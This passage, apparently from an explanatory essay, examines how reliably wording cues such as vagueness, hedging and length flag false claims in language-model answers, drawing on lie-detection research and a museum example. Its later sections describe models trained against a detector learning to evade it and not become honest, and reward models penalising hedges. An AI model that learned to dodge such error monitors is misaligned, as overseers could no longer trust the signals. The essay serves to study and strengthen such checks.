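All the museum's claims come from one model, which avoids the problem with the hotel reviews. But the false claims may still be more common in long answers or in answers about obscure lighthouses. To control for this, the curator can pair each false claim with a true one about the same kind of fact, such as a keeper's name, from an answer of similar length about an equally well-documented lighthouse. The AUC is then the share of pairs in which the false claim has the vaguer wording, with ties counting as half. If vagueness has an AUC of 0.65 on all the claims but 0.51 on the pairs, it was mostly detecting length or obscurity.

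But matching on length hides part of a real signal if the model writes more *because* it lacks the fact. It is best to report both the matched and unmatched figures.

A new cue should also beat simpler ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with naive classifiers. Wang and Li, for example, raised the AUC of a length-based predictor by only 0.015 when they added the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of findings.

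### Fixing the cut-off in advance

A cue gives each claim a score, and the curator has to choose the cut-off at which a claim counts as too vague. Choosing the cut-off that works best on the test data makes any cue look more accurate than it is. With 50 true and 50 false claims, a useless cue would appear to be about 58% accurate on average if the curator could choose afterwards both the cut-off and whether high or low scores indicate a false claim. The extra accuracy disappears on the next batch. To avoid this, the curator should choose the cut-off on one set of answers, write it down and apply it unchanged to another set.

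A large sample doesn't guarantee that a cut-off will work elsewhere. Wang and Li report that a limit of 745 characters flags 68.7% of hallucinated outputs and passes 89.3% of clean ones. They seem to have chosen the limit on the same data they tested it on, but with 15,408 outputs, chance can't have improved the result much. However, how well the limit works depends on their mix of long diagnoses and short yes-or-no answers. If a hospital asked the five free-text models only for diagnoses, the rule would probably flag nearly everything.

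### New topics and a newer model

The final test applies the cue, with the same direction and cut-off, to something new, such as questions about shipwrecks. Without this step, a cue may work only on the set of questions used to develop it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a version of their detector on each of six collections and tested every version on all six. The version trained on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions and answers, had an AUC of 0.80 on that collection but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. Qiu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 pairs of true and altered texts. Both improved on new examples from the same source but got worse on English texts and agent records from other sources.

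A detector trained on one set of texts does sometimes work on another. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model insert errors into reviews of scientific papers and trained detectors to find them. A detector trained on reviews from one machine learning conference had an F1 of 0.86 on reviews from a second conference, compared with 0.90 for a detector trained on the second conference's own reviews. Changing the model that inserted the errors also made little difference. But the two conferences cover the same field, and the researchers used the same list of error types throughout, so this was an easier test than moving to a different subject.

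The curator should repeat the test whenever the museum changes models. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the cue no longer works. If the AUC were well below 0.5, the cue would have reversed, and staff following the old rule would check the claims most likely to be right.

### What a flag means

Suppose that vagueness passes all these tests, with sensitivity and specificity both at 70%. That would match the best that psychologists' methods usually achieve on human lies. The probability that a flagged answer is confabulated would still depend on the base rate of confabulation. The table shows this for 1,000 answers, each making one claim.

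| False answers | Errors flagged | True answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% | 2% |
| 13% | 91 | 261 | 26% | 6% |
| 30% | 210 | 210 | 50% | 16% |
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% | 30% |

At a base rate of 5%, the cue flags 35 of the 50 false answers and 285 (30%) of the 950 true ones, so only 35 of the 320 flags are correct. At a base rate of 30%, 210 of 420 flags are correct. The last row shows the balanced mix that laboratory tests often use, which makes a flag look far more trustworthy than it would be in most real collections of answers.

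The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of an error after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whatever the base rate. An AUC of 0.60 is closer to what wording has achieved on machine text. At a balanced cut-off, a cue with that AUC has a multiplier of only about 1.3, so a positive result would raise a 13% chance of error to 17%.

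The 13% row uses the earlier figure for Claude Fable 5.2's answers on a hard test of factual recall, so the rate for everyday questions may well be lower. Other tasks can have much higher rates. In Wang and Li's 2026 study, between 21% and 99% of outputs contained an error, depending on the model and the type of question. A published rate can't replace a count from the museum's own answers.

Lin and colleagues provide a real example of the problem. They searched 1,161 human-written reviews and found 20 genuine errors. Their detector, trained only on inserted errors, caught all 20, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about 83%. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors. If each error was in a different review, that makes about 252 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags were correct. If half the reviews had contained an error, 82% of the flags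 would have been correct.

### Flagging or checking

A cue this weak can't show whether a particular answer is true. When 13% of claims are wrong, a flagged claim is still right about three times out of four.

The cue can help staff decide which answers to check first. If they have time to check only 352 of the 1,000 answers, they would find 91 of the 130 errors by checking the ones the cue flags, compared with about 46 by picking at random. They don't need a cut-off, since they can start with the vaguest answers and stop when they run out of time.

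Whether this saves work overall depends on how long a check takes and how much work a missed error causes. Suppose it takes three minutes to look up a claim in the records, and the museum spends 30 minutes on corrections for each error that reaches a visitor. A check then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 3/30, or 10%. Only the flagged answers are worth checking by this measure, since their error rate is 26%, compared with 6% for unflagged answers.

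| What staff check | Minutes spent checking | Minutes spent on missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Everything | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Flagged answers only | 1,056 | 1,170 | 2,226 |

The cue saves 774 minutes compared with checking everything, or about 46 seconds per answer, so it is worth using only if scoring an answer takes less time than that. Software can count vague words almost instantly, but a trained rater working through a list like CBCA would probably take longer than 46 seconds. Detectors with access to the model vary in speed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that one based on token probabilities added 2 milliseconds per answer and one based on internal states added about a tenth of a second, while a repeated-sampling method had to run the model ten more times.

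The saving is easily lost. With an AUC of 0.60 instead of about 0.77, each unflagged answer would have a 10.1% chance of being false. That is just above the threshold for checking, so staff should check everything and the cue saves nothing. The cue also saves nothing if a missed error wastes two hours, because a check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2.5%, which includes every answer even with the stronger cue.

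Faster checks have the same effect. If a search tool cut the time per check to one minute, the line would fall to 3.3% and staff should again check everything. Qiu and colleagues found that web search results improved models' ability to detect, locate and correct errors, generally more than longer reasoning did. The gains depended on the quality of the results and how well the model used them.

Automatic checking can't always replace a person, however. Lin and colleagues gave four existing verification programs relevant passages from each paper, and all four performed close to chance at telling altered reviews from the originals. A weak cue is most useful for material like this, where checking a claim takes an expert's time, there are too many claims to check, and a missed error does little harm.

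## What happens to a cue when people or models adapt to it

A cue that works today may fail later if writers change how they write. People can do this on purpose by learning what raters look for. A language model's wording can change simply because its developers train it further.

### Liars who know the criteria

In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) asked 45 people to describe a short video. Some had watched it, while the rest had only an outline of its content and had to pretend they had seen it. Some of these liars first learned about CBCA. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth-tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements truthful. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference between informed liars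 and truth-tellers.

In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 180 people, from six-year-olds to undergraduates. In the main version, truth-tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter while someone came in and wiped formulas off a blackboard. Liars had to claim that this had happened to them.

Everyone received "light" coaching, which was advice to give plenty of detail. About half also received "heavy" coaching, which took less than ten minutes. The experimenter told the liars in this group to report what people said and felt, and to invent a mishap, such as dropping some of the game's discs. The liars then rehearsed, and the experimenter prompted them for anything missing. Finally, the experimenter told them they could admit forgetting small things and correct themselves. Truth-tellers received matching advice about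 the real event.

The table gives the average scores. The two CBCA averages for heavy coaching are estimates from the other published averages.

| Score | Truth-tellers | Liars | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA (0 to 15), light coaching | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| CBCA, heavy coaching | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| RM (0 to 5), light coaching | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| RM, heavy coaching | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.7 |

After heavy coaching, CBCA scores no longer differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers. The change in the gap wasn't significant either, partly because coaching also helped the truth-tellers. But an honest witness usually has no coach, so it is more realistic to compare heavily coached liars with lightly coached truth-tellers, and these two groups had about the same CBCA scores.

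RM still separated the heavily coached groups, but this doesn't show that it resists coaching. Nobody coached the participants on RM, and a liar who knew its criteria might have done better. Some of the CBCA advice may have lowered participants' RM scores, because describing what other people were thinking can add cognitive operations, which count against an account in RM. That would explain why heavy coaching lowered the truth-tellers' RM scores.

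The youngest children, aged six to eight, averaged 5.3 on CBCA with or without heavy coaching. Their coaching covered only three criteria because some young children in an earlier experiment clearly hadn't understood the full instructions. Vrij and colleagues think longer training might work on children this young but would be difficult.

Some liars may get high CBCA scores without coaching. Among the liars in this experiment, scores correlated at −0.39 with social anxiety and at 0.29 with skill at manipulating people. Among truth-tellers, social anxiety made no difference to scores. A liar's high score may therefore partly reflect how comfortable they are with other people.

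Language models have made this kind of adaptation easier. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used one to rewrite people's invented life stories so that they would seem true. Human judges and a trained classifier each fell to chance when the rewriting targeted their kind of judge, but otherwise still did better than chance. Using more than one kind of detector may therefore offer some protection, as long as liars don't target all of them.

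### Which cues liars would choose

Knowing a criterion helps a liar only if they are willing and able to use it. Maier, Niehaus and colleagues (2018) studied willingness in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*. They asked 135 people to imagine that they had to give their boss a false but convincing reason for being late, or lose their job. The participants rated each criterion from −2 (would badly damage my credibility) to +2 (would greatly strengthen it). The table gives some of the average ratings, with a judgement of how hard each criterion would be for a liar to imitate.

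| Criterion | Average rating | Cost of imitating it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions and feelings | +0.71 | Very little |
| Everyday routines | +0.54 | Very little, if the liar uses their real routine |
| Self-deprecation | +0.36 | A sentence, and some pride |
| Reported conversation | 0.00 | Little, but the lines have to sound natural |
| Admitted memory gaps | −0.21 | A sentence |
| Unexpected complications | −0.34 | An invented incident that fits the rest of the story |
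| Spontaneous corrections | −0.92 | A sentence |
| Superfluous details | −0.96 | Some imagination |
| Unusual details | −0.97 | More imagination, and a risk of sounding implausible |

People said they would include self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator (+0.44), the two criteria that barely separated true accounts from invented ones in the meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues. Their choice may depend on the lie. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier study, involving a false accusation of rape, in which participants thought both would hurt their credibility.

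Corrections and admitted gaps are easy to imitate. They can work as signs of truth only while liars believe that they make an account look bad, and the heavy coaching contradicted that belief in one sentence. Unusual details and complications should be harder to fake because a liar has to think of them. Maier and colleagues cite a study of children whose invented accounts scored higher on CBCA overall than their true ones. Three criteria still separated the two kinds of account: complications, related events, and details that the child reported accurately but didn't understand. However, a coach can also supply a complication, as with the suggestion about the dropped discs.

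The ratings come from a questionnaire about an imaginary lie, so people might behave differently in a police interview. The ratings also don't measure ability, and someone who wants to describe convincing emotions may do it badly.

The difficulties listed in the table largely disappear for a language model. It can add a correction, an odd detail or a reported conversation to a false story as easily as to a true one, and it has no pride or fear to overcome.

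### A cue that can survive disclosure

The verifiability approach may work better when people know about it. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and lied about it, and from 43 innocent people. They warned half of the participants that someone would check whether their details were verifiable. The warning led truth-tellers to give more checkable details but had no such effect on liars, so the gap between the two groups widened.

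This makes sense if checkable details are harder for liars to provide than for truth-tellers. An honest person can name a witness at no risk, while a liar has to name someone who will contradict the story or persuade someone to confirm it. Knowing about the cue doesn't remove that difficulty, but a careful liar can reduce it by mixing in true details. For example, a thief could buy a coffee on the way to the theft and keep the receipt.

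In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the warned condition with 72 people in Amsterdam. The liars stole and copied an exam, then claimed to have spent the time on ordinary campus business. Truth-tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars gave 3.8. The effect size was 0.50, less than half the 1.14 in the original experiment. The study had no unwarned group, so it couldn't show whether the warning helped.

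Counting all the details worked better, with an effect of 0.80, as it also did in the original data. Verschuere and colleagues therefore question whether judging each detail's checkability is worth the effort. One reason to keep doing it is that liars who learn that raters count details can add as many uncheckable ones as they like. The researchers had warned people only about checkable details, so the experiment didn't test how well the simpler count works when people know about it.

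Only 46% of the participants thought the interviewer was likely to check what they wrote. Among this group, the effect for checkable details was 0.64, but the sample was too small to show that this was a real increase. If the cue depends on fear of being checked, a warning should have little effect on people who don't believe it.

Meta-analyses have found similar results. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.42 for checkable details across 20 comparisons. Vrij and colleagues report that the effect rises to 0.80 when interviewers ask people to include details that an investigator can check, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66%, compared with 58% for the overall average. But a second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found a smaller effect when people had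 an incentive to appear credible, and real suspects have a strong incentive to do so.

A model has no such fear, so asking it for sources helps only if someone looks them up.

### How training changes a model's wording

Developers can weaken a cue without trying to hide anything. In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Further training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused sentence pattern, points out that even a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

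Developers often use a reward model, a program that learns to predict such preferences and then scores new answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They hedged some answers by beginning them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others direct. All five tended to prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained to score well with these reward models would earn higher scores by dropping hedges from both true and false answers.

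If a model learns to hedge less in all its answers, hedges can become rarer without becoming a less accurate sign of error. Suppose that hedges appear in 30% of a model's false answers and 10% of its true ones, and that training removes four-fifths of the hedges from each group. Hedges then appear in 6% of false answers and 2% of true ones. A hedge still triples the odds that an answer is false, but only 6% of false answers now contain one.

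Hedges were already rare in 2023. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models from that year expressed a degree of certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers by default, and in 65% when told to. If 30% of a model's answers were wrong and only 5% contained a hedge, hedges could flag at most a sixth of the errors. The small models that Kim and colleagues tested more recently also rarely expressed doubt unless asked to.

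Post-training can also weaken signals that readers can't see, such as token probabilities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models 22,267 factual questions, comparing each model's base version, which had only been pretrained, with a version tuned to follow instructions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768.

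Confident correct answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a more useful figure. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from about 3% to 26%. Trusting answers with a probability above 95% would have worked well for the base model and poorly for the tuned one.

Differences in prompting explain only part of the change. When tuned models got the same kind of prompt as base models, they still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. The researchers also report that the AUC of semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. Other researchers have had much better results with semantic entropy, so the near-chance result may be specific to these models and questions. The study measured probabilities, not wording, so it can't show that the answers sounded more certain.

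### Training can push a cue either way

Some training increases hedging. UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs of answers rated by GPT-4, counts expressing uncertainty as part of honesty. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that can read images, on preferences based on another model's ratings. After training, the model used "appear to be" and similar phrases about twice as often across three sets of test questions, and "seem to be" about four times as often. These counts don't show whether the extra hedges were in the false statements. If the hedges were spread evenly across true and false statements, they wouldn't help a reader decide which statements to check.

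Training on human feedback can also make a model vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after such training. In a simulated marketplace, users were more satisfied with the trained model, but it used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 10%. A curator who treats vague wording as a sign of error could therefore be flagging a general habit of the trained model.

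Length, the surface feature that has best predicted error so far, may be no more stable. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct solutions to maths problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the long versions, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Developers trained the newer ones on data meant to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Training with the older reward model might teach a model to add words to its correct answers, and training with the newer ones might teach it to keep its wrong answers short. Either change would weaken the link between length and error.

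Expressions of doubt seem especially sensitive to training. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared word frequencies before and after two kinds of training and found that the frequency of words expressing uncertainty changed far more than that of other words. A new version of a model could therefore hedge very differently from the old one even if the rest of its writing is much the same.

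### Using a cue to select answers

Developers might also use a cue directly to remove suspicious answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them false, and the developers discard every answer the cue flags, which is 60% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones.

| | All answers | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| False | 300 | 120 |
| True | 700 | 560 |
| Share that are false | 30% | 18% |
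| False answers the cue flags | 180 | 0 |

Discarding the flagged answers cuts the share of false answers from 30% to about 18% and also removes 140 true ones. This may be worthwhile. But anyone who later applied the cue to the remaining answers would detect none of the 120 false ones, because the developers kept only answers that it didn't flag.

Suppose the developers then train the model on the 680 answers they kept. The model might learn to give fewer false answers, or it might learn only to avoid the flagged wording and still be wrong 30% of the time. The number of flags would fall in both cases, perhaps to zero, so someone would have to check a sample of the new answers against the facts to find out which had happened.

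A more accurate detector makes honesty more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In research published in 2025, training a model with a lie detector in the loop produced either honesty or evasion of the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and how closely the training held the model to an honest reference.

### Keeping a cue useful

The simplest precaution is to use a cue only for measurement, not for training. This preserves it as an independent check, but developers give up any improvement that training on it could have brought. It is also hard to keep the cue out of training completely. Raters who dislike hedges affect how much the model hedges, even if nobody has told them to look for hedging. A developer who compares ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags is also selecting on the cue, even if it was never used in training.

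An organisation that uses someone else's model can't control its training, so it has to retest the cue after each update. The museum could keep a fixed set of questions about lighthouses and count how often vague words appear in the answers, which takes almost no work and needs no fact-checking. If the share of flagged answers drops from 30% to 10%, the old cut-off is probably out of date. The cue could also stop working without changing that share, so staff still need to fact-check some of the answers.

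A small retest can miss a cue's gradual decline. If only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, the retest would probably detect a complete reversal, but not a fall in AUC from 0.60 to 0.55.

Developers can also try to repair a cue. Fein and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of their reward models to weaken the bias against hedging. The adjusted models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on those they had misjudged. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains the answering model on answers with added hedges. The researchers sample several answers to estimate the model's confidence in each statement, then add hedges that match it.

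This would make hedges more informative, and some errors would no longer count as model confabulation because the answers would be hedged. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would look confident by this measure, so it would learn to state that answer without a hedge.

Checks tied to facts are harder to defeat by rewording alone. With people, the best-supported example is the Strategic Use of Evidence technique. Suppose an interviewer has video of a suspect collecting a package at a station. The interviewer first asks for an open-ended account, then reveals the evidence in steps, starting with a vague remark about a recent visit to the station. Liars tend to leave out or deny the visit, which contradicts the evidence. Some then change their story as the interviewer reveals more.

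Vrij and colleagues report an average effect size of 1.06 for consistency with the evidence across eight studies. They caution that researchers design these experiments so that the interviewer has useful evidence, which real investigators may lack. Brennen and Magnussen still consider this the best current advice for practitioners. Knowing about the technique helps a liar less than knowing the CBCA criteria would, because the liar still has to guess what evidence the interviewer has.

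If developers reward answers that match reliable records, a model can't earn the reward by rephrasing an error. It can still avoid errors by making fewer claims, so developers would also need to reward complete answers. A check can also test the wrong fact. For example, looking up whether a package exists won't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it.
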